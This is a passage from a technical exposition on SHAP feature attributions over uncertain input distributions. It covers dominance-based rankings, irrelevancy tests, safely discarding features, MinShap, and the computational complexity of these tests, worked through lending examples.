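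In the bank example with the wide interval for $p_y$, flag $z$ dominates flag $x$. Flag $y$ is incomparable to both, since it may be rarer or more common than either. Apart from ties, the box allows three of the six possible orderings: $z,x,y$; $z,y,x$; and $y,z,x$. At the centre of the box, the scores are 0.179 for $z$, 0.168 for $y$ and 0.154 for $x$. An analyst who computed only these scores might report the full ranking $z,y,x$, even though only the ranking of $z$ above $x$ holds throughout the box.

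Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, argue for such rankings in a related setting. They vary the model rather than the distribution, and keep only the statements that hold for every model with a good enough fit. In a small demonstration, they trained five neural networks on data with four inputs, the first two of which played exactly symmetric roles. Four of the networks gave the second input more importance than the first, and one did the reverse. Two existing methods, one averaging the scores and the other the ranks, both put the second input ahead of the first. But the network that favoured the first input had the second-lowest test error of the five, so there was no good reason to discount it. The partial order leaves the first two inputs incomparable and places both above the third. This seems right, since the data give no basis for ranking either of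 the two above the other.

They also prove that every relation in their partial order holds in the averaged rankings. The same is true of averages over a box of distributions. If $x$ dominates $y$, the average score of $x$ is at least as high as that of $y$, however one weights the distributions. A partial order therefore never contradicts an averaged ranking, but it ranks fewer pairs of inputs.

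Reading incomparable inputs as "equivalently important", as Laberge and colleagues suggest one could, can mislead when the data distribution is uncertain. At one corner of the bank's box, flag $y$ scores 0.285 and flag $z$ scores 0.205. At another, $y$ scores 0.034 and $z$ scores 0.134. The scores differ greatly in both populations, and the analyst does not know which flag scores higher. Laberge and colleagues also suggest letting background knowledge decide between such inputs, and here the useful knowledge is how common flag $y$ is.

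For many purposes it is enough to sort the inputs into tiers, so that every input in a higher tier dominates every input in a lower one. The finest such division puts two inputs in the same tier when they are incomparable or connected by a chain of incomparable pairs. Suppose flag $x$ occurs in 10% to 20% of applications, flag $y$ in 40% to 60% and flag $z$ in 50% to 70%. Flags $y$ and $z$ are incomparable, but each dominates $x$, so they form the upper tier and $x$ the lower one. Zhu and colleagues describe the same kind of tiers for trees with uncertain leaf values, although in their experiments they use "dominance" for what we call interval separation.

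Tiers can lose information. In the box with the wide interval for $p_y$, flag $y$ is incomparable to both $x$ and $z$, so all three fall into one tier, which doesn't show that $z$ dominates $x$.

Attributions are often used to report the $k$ most important inputs. A set of $k$ inputs has the $k$ highest scores under every distribution in the box exactly when each input in the set dominates each input outside it. The order within the set can still depend on the distribution. In the two-tier example, $\{y,z\}$ is a certified top-2 set, although no flag is certified to come first.

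We can sometimes certify that an input is among the top $k$ even when we cannot certify the whole top-$k$ set. In the box with the wide interval for $p_y$, there is no certified top-2 set, because second place may go to $x$, $y$ or $z$. But $z$ always outranks $x$, so only $y$ can rank above $z$, and $z$ is always among the top two. In general, an input that dominates at least $n-k$ others is always among the top $k$.

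### Where the corners are not enough

The vertex theorem applies to comparisons between two inputs, but not to every statement about a ranking. In the bank's box, flag $y$ ranks last at the four corners with $p_y=0.1$ and first at the other four, where $p_y=0.9$. Yet it ranks second at some points inside the box. With $p_x=0.4$, $p_y=0.5$ and $p_z=0.6$, for example, the scores are 0.19 for $z$, 0.17 for $y$ and 0.14 for $x$.

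If the same ranking holds at every corner, it holds throughout the box, because a ranking is a set of pairwise comparisons. If the ranking differs between corners, the box may also contain rankings that appear at no corner. An input may even rank higher or lower inside the box than at any corner, because its position depends on several comparisons at once.

For a similar reason, an input that no other input dominates may be unable to rank first. Troffaes includes a bet in the coin example that pays 2.35 whatever happens. A bet paying 3 for heads and 2 for tails has a higher expected gain than this constant bet if the probability of heads is above 35%, and a bet paying 4 for tails and nothing for heads does if it is below about 41%. Every permitted coin falls into at least one of these ranges, so the constant bet is never the best. But neither of the other two bets beats it for every coin,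 and it remains maximal. To find out whether an input could rank first, an analyst has to look for a distribution under which it does.

### Signed scores and magnitudes

Dominance compares signed scores, which can give odd results when some of them are negative.

Take a model with two inputs that outputs 1 unless $x=1$ and $y=0$. For instance, a lender accepts everyone except people who have missed a payment ($x=1$) and have no guarantor ($y=0$). The entity is 00, an applicant with no missed payment and no guarantor. The lender accepts this applicant, and the scores are

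$$\phi_x=p_x\left(1-\tfrac12p_y\right),\qquad \phi_y=-\tfrac12\,p_xp_y .$$

The clean payment record counts in the applicant's favour, and the lack of a guarantor counts against. Adding a third input $w$ that the model does not use, such as whether the application arrived on a weekday or a weekend, leaves the scores of $x$ and $y$ unchanged. The score of $w$ is 0 under every distribution. Since the score of $y$, $-\tfrac12p_xp_y$, is never positive, $w$ dominates $y$, even though the model uses $y$ and not $w$.

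The result is correct for signed scores, since having no effect is more favourable than having a harmful one. But reporting it as "the day of the week mattered more than the guarantor" would be a mistake.

An ignored input $w$ is still useful as a reference point. Another input dominates $w$ exactly when that input's score is never negative, and $w$ dominates it exactly when its score is never positive. An input is therefore ambiguous exactly when it is incomparable to $w$. Cifuentes and colleagues use this in a proof, adding an ignored input to a model to turn a question about ambiguity into one about dominance.

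For a rejected applicant, the inputs with the lowest scores in a signed order did the most to cause the rejection, so the reasons to report are a certified bottom set. Swapping the model's two outputs, so that 1 means "reject", changes the sign of every score and reverses the signed order, but leaves a ranking by absolute value unchanged.

To compare magnitudes, we first check the sign of each score. Suppose neither score changes sign within the box. Write $s_x=1$ if the score of $x$ is never negative and $s_x=-1$ if it is never positive, and likewise for $y$. Then

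$$|\phi_x|-|\phi_y|=s_x\phi_x-s_y\phi_y ,$$

which is again multilinear, so its sign at the corners settles the comparison. Laberge and colleagues use the same device for their sets of models. In the two-input rule, $|\phi_x|-|\phi_y|=p_x(1-p_y)$, which is never negative. The payment record has at least as large a magnitude as the guarantor in every possible population, and the guarantor has at least as large a magnitude as the ignored input. From the top, the signed order is $x$, $w$, $y$, and the order by magnitude is $x$, $y$, $w$.

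If a score changes sign, its absolute value is no longer multilinear, so checking only the corners can give the wrong ranking. In the example with two kinds of loan, loan size was ambiguous, with a score of $\tfrac12p_x(p_y-p_z)$. The magnitude of this score is at least 0.01 at each of the box's eight corners, but it is 0 for a population in the box where 45% of applicants have a payslip and 45% have a guarantor. An input with a constant score of 0.005 would therefore rank below loan size at every corner but above it in that population.

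The difficulty arises only when the score that is supposed to be larger in magnitude changes sign within the box. Because that score varies continuously, it must be 0 somewhere in the box. For the claim to hold, the other input's score would have to be 0 wherever the first score is. This is rare, and a single counterexample is enough to reject the claim.

Checking the corners is still enough if the input that is supposed to be larger keeps its sign, even when the other input changes sign. Let $x$ be the input with constant sign $s_x$. Its magnitude is at least that of $y$ exactly when neither $s_x\phi_x-\phi_y$ nor $s_x\phi_x+\phi_y$ is ever negative. Both expressions are multilinear, so we can check them at the corners.

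We can now compare all three inputs in the example with two kinds of loan. The missing payslip has a score of $-p_y(1-\tfrac12p_x)$, and the missing guarantor has a score of $-\tfrac12p_xp_z$.

| Input | SHAP interval | Range of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| loan size | −0.02 to 0.06 | 0 to 0.06 |
| guarantor | −0.10 to −0.03 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| payslip | −0.54 to −0.32 | 0.32 to 0.54 |

By signed score, the loan size ranks first, the guarantor second and the payslip last, and their intervals are separated. By magnitude, the payslip clearly ranks first. The ranges of the other two overlap, but the guarantor's magnitude minus the loan size's is $\tfrac12p_x(p_z-|p_y-p_z|)$, which is zero or more at every corner. Because the guarantor's score keeps its sign, checking the corners is enough to rank it second. The order by magnitude is therefore the reverse of the signed order, and both hold for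 every population in the box.

Laberge and colleagues would leave the loan size out of such a ranking, since they include only inputs whose attributions have the same sign in all the models. For example, when they explained the price of the cheapest house in a dataset, they omitted the missing garage under this rule, although its attribution looked clearly negative in the best-fitting model. The rule keeps people from assuming a direction that is uncertain. But it also discards useful information, because the lender can establish that the loan size had the smallest effect of the three without knowing whether that effect helped or hurt.

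## Does a zero attribution mean that an input can be dropped?

The lender in the last example can't remove the question about loan size from the application form, because loan size determines which document an applicant needs. This is true even though loan size had the smallest effect of the three inputs and its SHAP interval, −0.02 to 0.06, includes zero.

An input has a possible zero over a box of distributions if its score is zero under at least one of them, and it is zero throughout if its score is zero under all of them. The irrelevancy test of Cifuentes and colleagues checks for a possible zero. They present it as the natural extension of the usual check, which counts an input as irrelevant if its score is zero under a single known distribution.

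### What one learns from the irrelevancy test

An input has a possible zero exactly when its SHAP interval contains zero, because the score varies continuously over the box and takes every value in the interval. By the vertex theorem, we only need to find one corner where the score is zero or less and one where it is zero or more.

The zero often lies away from the corners, but it is easy to locate once we have two corners where the score has opposite signs. We move from one corner to the other, changing one probability at a time. At some step the score reaches or crosses zero, and because it is linear in the probability being changed, we can find the exact point by solving a linear equation. For the loan size, with $p_x=0.2$ and $p_z=0.5$, the score rises from −0.01 to 0.01 as $p_y$ goes from 0.4 to 0.6, and it is zero at $p_y=0.5$. Finding the two corners is harder, even for decision trees.

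A negative answer to the test shows that the model uses the input, because an input that the model ignores always scores zero. The missing payslip had a SHAP interval of −0.54 to −0.32, so the lender knows that the model uses the payslip and that its absence counts against the applicant in every plausible population.

A positive answer establishes much less than a negative one. If an analyst knows nothing about the population and lets every probability range from 0 to 1, every input of every model can have a zero attribution, because the closed form contains the factor $p_x$, which is 0 when everyone shares the entity's value of $x$. Analysts who used this test to drop inputs would therefore drop more of them when they knew less about the population.

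A score that can be zero may also be zero in only a tiny part of the box. The loan size scores zero only where payslips and guarantors are exactly equally common, or where nobody wants a large loan. In general, if all the box's intervals have positive width and the score is nonzero anywhere in the box, the set of distributions that make it zero has zero volume.

### An input that reverses every decision and scores zero

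An input can have a possible zero even when every decision depends on it. For example, the three-input model $x$ XOR ($y$ OR $z$) accepts when exactly one of two conditions holds: $x$ is 1, or at least one of $y$ and $z$ is 1. Changing $x$ reverses the output for all eight possible entities.

The entity is 000, which the model rejects. With $x=0$ the output is 1 if $y$ or $z$ is 1, and with $x=1$ it is the opposite, so the difference is $D=-1+2u_y+2u_z-2u_yu_z$. Dividing each coefficient by one more than the number of inputs in its product gives

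$$\phi_x=p_x\left(-1+p_y+p_z-\tfrac23\,p_yp_z\right).$$

If $p_y=p_z=t$, the bracket is zero when $2t^2-6t+3=0$. The only solution between 0 and 1 is $t=(3-\sqrt3)/2$, or about 0.634. There are many other zeros with $p_y\neq p_z$, such as $p_y=1/2$ and $p_z=3/4$. None of these zeros depends on $p_x$.

To see how the zero arises, take $p_x=1/2$, $p_y=1/2$ and $p_z=3/4$, and work through the marginal contributions of $x$.

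| Inputs already held at 0 | Expected output | Expected output with $x$ also held at 0 | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.875 | +0.375 | 1/3 |
| $y$ | 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 1/6 |
| $z$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1/6 |
| $y$ and $z$ | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1/3 |

If we learn $x=0$ first, acceptance becomes more likely, because most of the population has $y$ or $z$ equal to 1. If we already know that $y$ and $z$ are 0, learning $x=0$ makes rejection certain. The weighted changes are 0.125, about 0.042, 0 and about −0.167, which sum to exactly zero.

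In this population, $y$ scores −0.1875 and $z$ scores −0.3125, so an analyst who drops the input whose score is closest to zero would drop $x$. But for any given $y$ and $z$, the model accepts one value of $x$ and rejects the other. A model without $x$ must give both values the same output, so with $p_x=1/2$ it disagrees with the original on half the population.

The irrelevancy test is positive whenever the SHAP interval contains zero, so the analyst doesn't have to choose probabilities that produce one of these zeros exactly. If $p_x$ is 1/2 and $p_y$ and $p_z$ each lie between 0.6 and 0.7, the SHAP interval of $x$ runs from −0.02 to about 0.037, which contains zero, so the test is positive.

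A player who never changes the payoff has a Shapley value of zero, but *Null importance* (2026) points out that a player with a value of zero may still change the payoff. In the XOR example, this happens because contributions of opposite sign cancel.

### When zero throughout means that the model ignores the input

Such a cancellation cannot persist across a whole box if every probability's interval has positive width. In that case, an input's attribution is zero throughout the box exactly when changing the input never changes the model's output.

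One direction is immediate. If the model ignores $x$, then $D$ is zero everywhere, all its coefficients $a_T$ are zero, and so is the score. For the other direction, recall the closed form:

$$\phi_x=p_x\sum_T\frac{a_T}{|T|+1}\prod_{i\in T}p_i.$$

Suppose this is zero throughout the box. The interval for $p_x$ has positive width, so it contains a value above 0. If we fix $p_x$ at that value, the sum must be zero for all permitted values of the other probabilities. We pick one, say $p_1$, and write the sum as $A+Bp_1$, where $A$ and $B$ involve only the remaining probabilities. A straight line that is zero at two different points is zero everywhere, so $A$ and $B$ are zero. We then split $A$ and $B$ in the same way using the next probability, and continue until none is left. This leaves the separate coefficients $a_T/(|T|+1)$, which are all zero, so every $a_T$ is zero. Hence $D$ is zero everywhere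 and the model ignores $x$.

The test works for any entity and any intervals of positive width. For example, one applicant's scores over a box in which each probability varies by a thousandth are enough to determine whether the model uses the input for anyone. To check the condition, one computes the score at every corner of the box and sees whether all the scores are zero. Checking a single distribution drawn at random from inside the box takes less computation and is almost as good. If the model uses the input, the distributions that give it a zero score fill no volume, so the random one gives it a nonzero score with probability 1, provided the arithmetic is exact.

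*Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) defines the same property without any distribution. It calls an input useful if changing that input changes the output for at least one entity. An input can appear in a model's formula and still not be useful. For example, a formula in the paper requires both "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_5$" and "not $x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_5$". This simplifies to "not $x_2$ or $x_5$", so $x_1$ has no effect. The paper also proposes ranking inputs by the number of entities for which changing the input would change the output. Effects cannot cancel out in this count. In the XOR example, $x$ gets the maximum of eight, while $y$ and $z$ get four each.

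### Boxes with fixed probabilities

The equivalence can fail when the analyst treats some probabilities as known exactly. If $p_y=1/2$ and $p_z=3/4$ in the XOR example and only $p_x$ varies, then the attribution of $x$ is zero for every value of $p_x$, even though changing $x$ reverses every decision.

The earlier model that accepts when its two inputs are equal is an even simpler case. For the entity 00, the score of $x$ is $p_x(1-p_y)$. If everyone in the population has $y=1$, this score is zero for every value of $p_x$, even though changing $x$ still changes the output for everyone.

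On the other hand, fixing a probability at the entity's own value is harmless. Suppose no applicant at the bank has flag $x$ or flag $y$, so $p_x=p_y=0$. The score of flag $z$ for the applicant 000 is then zero whatever $p_z$ is. The bank's rule uses $z$ in general, but a single flag never leads to rejection, so $z$ makes no difference to anyone in this population. The proof above also covers this case, because the terms that contain the fixed probabilities disappear and it still follows that $D$ is zero for everyone who shares the entity's values of the fixed inputs. The bank could drop $z$ as long as the other two flags remain absent.

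An analyst who knows some probabilities exactly can avoid the problem by replacing them with narrow intervals for this test. In the XOR example, replacing $p_y=1/2$ with the interval from 0.499 to 0.501 is enough to give $x$ a nonzero score. The scores will still be close to zero, however, so the analyst has to decide how small a score must be for an input to be negligible.

An input that the model uses can have arbitrarily small scores throughout a narrow box, but not throughout the widest box, where every probability ranges from 0 to 1. If a binary classifier with $n$ inputs uses $x$, the score of $x$ reaches a magnitude of at least $1/n$ somewhere in the widest box. To see this, let $T$ be a set with a nonzero coefficient $a_T$ such that no smaller set inside $T$ has one. When the inputs in $T$ are 1 and the rest are 0, $D$ equals $a_T$, which must then be 1 or −1. In a population where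 everyone differs from the entity on $x$ and on every input in $T$, but agrees with it on everything else, the score is $a_T/(|T|+1)$. Its magnitude is at least $1/n$ because $|T|+1$ is at most $n$.

### Dropping inputs by their average score

Analysts often discard the inputs with the lowest average absolute SHAP scores. These averages are taken over many entities under one distribution, rather than over one entity under many distributions. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) asked whether discarding inputs this way is sound. They list ten recent scientific papers that rely on such averages, including one that selected the top 20 of 48 variables for predicting physiological age. They say scientists have mostly used the averages to choose which inputs to study further, and have been careful about removing any.

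They define an input as safe to discard over a set of cases if any two cases in the set that agree on all the other inputs get the same output. The model can then compute its output for those cases without that input. They study the most widely used version of SHAP, which draws the missing values from the population without regard to the values that are held fixed.

An input can be unsafe to drop even if its average attribution is exactly zero. In one constructed example, a model has two numerical inputs whose data lie on a ring. The first input's attribution is zero at every point on the ring, although the model's output clearly depends on that input there. This is possible because the attribution calculation combines one case's first input with another case's second input. Many of these combinations lie off the ring, where there are no data, and one can choose the model's outputs there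 to cancel the effect on the ring.

They found such models with a linear program. SHAP scores are linear in the model's outputs, so on a grid, linear constraints can set the first input's score to zero in every cell that contains data. Under these constraints, the program maximises the difference between the outputs of two cells that differ only in the first input.

In an even smaller case, built by hand, a lender has three branches and a model that estimates the chance of repayment. Branches A and B serve only new customers, and branch C serves only returning ones.

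| Branch | Customer | Share of population | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | new | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| B | new | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| C | returning | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A | returning | 0 | 0 |
| B | returning | 0 | 1 |
| C | new | 0 | 1/2 |

Suppose a new customer is at branch A. The average output is 1/2. If we fix the branch first, half of the customers we fill in are new and half are returning, so the expected output is $(2/3+0)/2=1/3$, a change of −1/6. If we fix the customer type first, the expected output stays at 1/2, and adding the branch raises it to 2/3, a change of +1/6. The two changes average to zero, so the branch scores zero. It also scores zero for customers of B and C, and its average over all real customers is zero. Yet the model's predicted chance of repayment for new customers is twice as high at A as at B.

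The outputs for returning customers at A and B never affect anyone, since there are no such customers, but they hide the effect of the branch. Someone could exploit this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite 2020 work by Slack and others that used the same weakness to make an unfair model look fair.

### Averaging over shuffled data

They remedy this by including the combinations that do not occur. They define the extended distribution as the product of the marginals, so each input keeps its own distribution from the data, but all inputs become independent. The extended support is the set of all combinations that can occur under this distribution, which for the lender is all six rows of the table.

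Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, with this change, one can drop an input over the extended support if and only if its SHAP score is zero for every case there. In the lender's example, the branch scores −1/3 for a returning customer at A and +1/3 for one at B, so the lender cannot drop it.

The proof treats the score as the difference between two averages of expected outputs, one with the input held and one without. The second average never depends on the input. If the score is always zero, the two averages are equal, so the first doesn't depend on the input either. The proof must then show that the first average determines the original model uniquely and can be independent of the input only if the model is too. This is harder when inputs are correlated, because the operations of averaging over different inputs then no longer commute. The proof handles this case with tools from the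 theory of Lie algebras.

Exact zeros are rare in practice, so they also give a bound for small averages. Let the model have $n$ inputs and outputs between 0 and 1, and suppose that the average absolute score of an input is at most $\epsilon$, where both the cases and the missing values come from the extended distribution. Then there is a function $g$ that does not use the input and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f-g)^2\right]\le n^2\epsilon,$$

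where $f$ is the model and the expectation is again over the extended distribution.

The bound is loose. A constant output of 1/2 is always within 1/2 of the model's output, so its mean squared error is at most 1/4 even without the theorem. The bound is therefore useful only if $\epsilon$ is below $1/(4n^2)$, which is about 0.004 for eight inputs and 0.0006 for twenty. For the lender, the average over the extended distribution is 1/12, so the bound is 1/3, while the actual error of a constant output of 1/2 is about 0.07.

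Most of the looseness in the bound comes from one step of the proof, which replaces the mean squared score with the larger mean absolute score. Without that step, the error is at most $n^2$ times the mean squared score, so the bound is useful whenever the root-mean-square score is below $1/(2n)$, or about 0.06 for eight inputs. An analyst who wants to use the guarantee should therefore average the squared scores rather than the absolute scores.

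The factor $n^2$ cannot be improved in this version. Consider a model that accepts when an odd number of its $n$ inputs are 1, in a population where each input is 1 half the time. Every input has a score of $1/(2n)$ or $-1/(2n)$ for every entity. With twenty inputs, each score is only 0.025 in magnitude. But after removing any single input, the best possible prediction is a constant 1/2, which has an error of exactly 1/4. An input with small scores can therefore still have a large effect when a model depends on many inputs jointly.

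In practice, most people compute SHAP scores with an approximation called KernelSHAP, which fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs for randomly chosen sets of held inputs. No known result bounded how far its answers are from the true scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid the problem by proving a bound for KernelSHAP directly:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f-g)^2\right]\le n^2(\epsilon+\eta).$$

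Here $\epsilon$ is the average absolute KernelSHAP score, and $\eta$ is the gap between that average on a finite sample and its value in the limit of unlimited data. The bound holds whether or not KernelSHAP is close to the true scores. The paper does not derive how fast $\eta$ shrinks to zero as the sample grows, but it cites earlier theory and experiments in which KernelSHAP converged quickly.

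The change to existing practice is small and requires no modification to the software. The analyst shuffles each column of the data table separately, which breaks the links between inputs but leaves each input's own distribution intact. The analyst then runs KernelSHAP on the shuffled table, using it both as the source of missing values and as the list of cases to explain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues aim to make a common practice sound. They don't recommend this method as a first choice for selecting inputs, since better ones exist.

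The guarantee applies to shuffled data, which can differ greatly from real data. If no case is more than $K$ times as common in the real data as in the shuffled data, the error on real data is at most $K$ times the error on shuffled data. $K$ is 2 for the lender, but 512 for ten binary inputs that always agree and are equally likely to be 0 or 1. When inputs are strongly correlated, the error may therefore be small on shuffled data but large on real data. The method also keeps inputs that matter only for combinations that never occur, even though these could be dropped.

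### Changing the entity or changing the distribution

When inputs are independent, shuffling leaves the distribution unchanged, because it is already the product of its marginals. The theorem on exact zeros then resembles the equivalence for boxes. Under the theorem, if every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, a model ignores an input exactly when that input scores zero for every entity under that one distribution. Under the equivalence for boxes, if every interval has positive width, a model ignores an input exactly when that input scores zero for one entity under every distribution in the box.

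Either approach shows that $x$ matters in the XOR example. With $p_x=p_y=1/2$ and $p_z=3/4$, the score of $x$ is 0 for the entity 000, but 0.375 for 010, about 0.417 for 001 and about 0.458 for 011. Its average magnitude over the population is 0.375. For the entity 000, lowering $p_z$ to 1/2 changes the score from 0 to about −0.083.

When scores are small but not zero, looking at more entities and changing the distribution can give very different impressions. In the model that accepts an odd number of 1s, the scores have magnitude 0.025 for every entity, so looking at more entities doesn't help. Changing the distribution does help, because for the entity with all inputs at 0, an input scores −1 in a population where everyone differs from the entity on that input alone.

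An average under one distribution also doesn't show how the error from dropping an input would change if the population changed. Suppose a bank rejects only applicants with both of two flags, $x$ and $y$. Half of all applicants have flag $x$, but only 1% have flag $y$. If the bank drops $x$ and accepts everyone, it errs in 0.5% of cases, which it may consider acceptable. If flag $y$ later spreads to half of all applicants, the error rises to 25%. For the applicant 00, the score of $x$ is $\tfrac12p_xp_y$, which rises from 0.0025 to 0.125. The bank could have seen this in advance by using a box that includes the higher value of $p_y$.

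### Inputs that a retrained model could do without

So far, dropping an input has meant removing it from a finished model. A developer who can retrain the model may be able to drop more. Suppose a dataset records income once in dollars and once in cents, and the trained model uses only the dollar figure. The dollar figure has a nonzero score and cannot be removed from that model, but a new model trained on the cents would do just as well. With retraining, either input can be dropped as long as the other remains. Conversely, a model may ignore an input that contains useful information because training failed to pick it up, so a score of zero throughout does not establish that the input is uninformative.

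Correlated inputs also make the scores harder to interpret. Suppose a model uses income in dollars and ignores a second input that gives the same income in cents. If one draws the missing values conditional on the known ones, knowing the cents reveals the dollars, so the cents get a share of the credit. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) notes that these conditional scores can be nonzero even for a variable that doesn't appear in the model. Treating a score of zero everywhere as equivalent to being ignored by the model therefore depends on assuming that the inputs are independent.

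Studying redundancy requires a different value function. Here $v(S)$ measures how well the best possible predictor that uses only the inputs in $S$ can predict the true outcome, whereas before it was the model's expected output. An input is redundant if adding it to all the others doesn't improve prediction. Its Shapley value under this $v$ may still be positive, because that value averages the input's contributions to sets of different sizes, including smaller sets where it does improve prediction. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (2020) proves that a redundant input can have a higher Shapley value than all the inputs needed for prediction combined. A developer who repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring input may therefore keep the wrong ones.

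In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) propose replacing the average with the minimum. They illustrate this with a chain in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and $X_3$ influences the outcome, with random noise added at each step. Once $X_3$ is known, the other two inputs add nothing. The table shows how each input's contribution depends on when it is added.

| Input | Added first | Added second | Added last | Shapley value | Minimum |
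|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 0 after either of the others | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| $X_2$ | 2 | 1 after $X_1$, 0 after $X_3$ | 0 | 5/6 | 0 |
| $X_3$ | 3 | 2 after $X_1$, 1 after $X_2$ | 1 | 11/6 | 1 |

All three Shapley values are positive, but only $X_3$ has a positive minimum, and it is the only input that a predictor needs.

The minimum identifies redundant inputs correctly under a condition that Zheng and Raskutti call null monotonicity, which means that if an input adds nothing to some set of inputs, it also adds nothing to any larger set. They derive this condition from two assumptions about the causal graph of the data. The first is that the outcome does not influence any input. The second, called faithfulness, is that variables are independent only when the graph's structure makes them so, not because effects happen to cancel.

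Their derivation does not always hold. Suppose a household's income is the sum of two independent incomes, apart from some small irregular amounts, and the outcome depends only on the first. The second income alone does not help predict the outcome, but it becomes useful once we know the household total, because it helps us work out the first income. An input can therefore add nothing to the empty set but something to a larger one, and neither assumption rules this out. The method only needs the derivation to hold when the larger set contains all the other inputs, and in that case it does. If the outcome influences none of the inputs, an input that still matters given all the others must be a direct cause of the outcome. Under faithfulness, a direct cause adds something to every set.

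Faithfulness excludes the kind of cancellation found in XOR rules. If the outcome is $x$ XOR $y$, and both inputs are independent and equal to 1 half the time, neither input alone helps predict the outcome. Each has a minimum contribution of zero, so the method would discard both, even though together they determine the outcome. The minimum is therefore no safer than the average for such rules.

Zheng and Raskutti sample random orders, train a new model each time they add an input, and keep an input if its smallest improvement across those orders exceeds a threshold based on the sampling noise. In simulations with 20 inputs and 3,000 cases, their method, MinShap, selected the right inputs more accurately than three others, including one that measures the loss from leaving out each input. But with small samples or many relevant inputs, it missed more of the relevant ones, and some of the other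 methods did better.

On the California Housing data, with random forests as the model, MinShap kept only latitude, longitude and median income out of eight inputs, while a competing method kept seven. Prediction error was about 9% higher with the three inputs than with the seven (0.346 against 0.316), so some of the discarded inputs were not redundant. With XGBoost as the model, MinShap kept four inputs and the difference in error was less than 1%.

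MinShap dropped house age, among other inputs, from both models. Using a version of the same data, Cifuentes and colleagues found that house age dominated latitude and longitude for the entity they plotted, even in a box estimated from small samples. These results are compatible because Cifuentes and colleagues ranked inputs by how far each pushed one decision tree towards a high valuation in one case, while Zheng and Raskutti looked for inputs that improve predictions across the whole dataset when a new model also has all the others.

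## How hard are the tests to compute?

Every test on a box reduces to computing scores at its corners. The total running time is the time to compute one score multiplied by the number of corners, and either factor can make a test infeasible.

Computer scientists call a problem easy if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof is hard. It is in coNP if every "no" has such a proof. The hardest questions in each class are called NP-complete and coNP-complete, and a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give one for all of NP and coNP. Most researchers believe no such method exists. The class #P contains counting problems, such as counting how many of the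 $2^n$ possible entities a formula accepts. Counting solutions is generally regarded as much harder than finding one, and a problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in #P.

### The cost of one score

A SHAP score is defined as a sum over $2^{n-1}$ groups of inputs. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute in general. But many types of model have a structure that makes the full sum unnecessary.

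Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that, when inputs are independent, computing SHAP scores is as hard as computing the model's expected output, up to a polynomial factor. One direction is simple. The scores add up to the model's output minus its expected output, so subtracting their sum from the model's output gives the expected output. If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected output is the number of accepted entities divided by $2^n$, so the scores also let us count the accepted entities.

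For the other direction, the score of $x$ is $p_x$ times the expected value of $D$, averaged over populations in which the other probabilities are a fraction $t$ of their real values. This expected value is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $n-1$, so its values at $n$ choices of $t$ determine the average. In the bank example with $p_x=p_y=1/2$, the expected value of $D$ for flag $z$ is 0 at $t=0$, 3/8 at $t=1/2$ and 1/2 at $t=1$. Simpson's rule, which is exact for polynomials up to degree three, gives an average of $(0+4\cdot\tfrac38+\tfrac12)/6=1/3$. The score is therefore $p_z/3$, as we found before. Van den Broeck and colleagues use a similar family of populations and solve a system of linear equations.

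*When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado, 2025) proves the same equivalence for other rules from game theory, besides the Shapley value, that satisfy a simple condition. If Shapley values are hard to compute for a model, switching to one of those rules would not make the computation easy.

The expected output of a decision tree is easy to compute. Each entity ends in exactly one leaf, so the expected output is the sum of the probabilities of the accepting leaves. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) gives a direct algorithm for a larger class, deterministic and decomposable circuits. These are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates with two restrictions. No entity makes two branches of an OR gate true at once, so their probabilities add. The branches of an AND gate share no inputs,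 so their probabilities multiply. The algorithm works upwards from the inputs and stores one number per group size at each gate, which takes about $|C|\,n^2$ arithmetic operations for a circuit with $|C|$ connections. Every decision tree converts easily into such a circuit, and the circuit can be exponentially smaller than any equivalent tree.

Without either restriction, the scores are #P-hard to compute, even when each input equals 1 with probability 1/2. One example is formulas that join AND conditions with OR, such as "$x$ and $y$, or $y$ and $z$", where both conditions can hold at once. Arenas and colleagues show that even deciding which of two inputs has the higher score is hard for these formulas, including those without negations. This rules out a fast dominance test for such models, even when the analyst knows the distribution exactly and the box is a single point.

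Van den Broeck and colleagues report that logistic regression and neural networks with sigmoid units are also #P-hard. A related case suggests why: a model that accepts when a weighted sum passes a threshold. Counting the entities it accepts means counting the sets of weights whose total is large enough. If the weights are long, unrelated numbers, there may be about as many different totals as sets. If they are small whole numbers, one can instead add one input at a time and track the probability of each possible total.

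*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the difficulty of computing Shapley scores for a tree ensemble, such as a random forest, depends on how the trees' outputs are combined. If the ensemble sums or averages them, the scores are easy to compute, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. If the trees vote and the output is the winning class, computing the scores is #P-hard even for independent inputs. The dominance and irrelevancy tests are defined for models that output 0 or 1, so the hard case, voting, is the relevant one for random forests.

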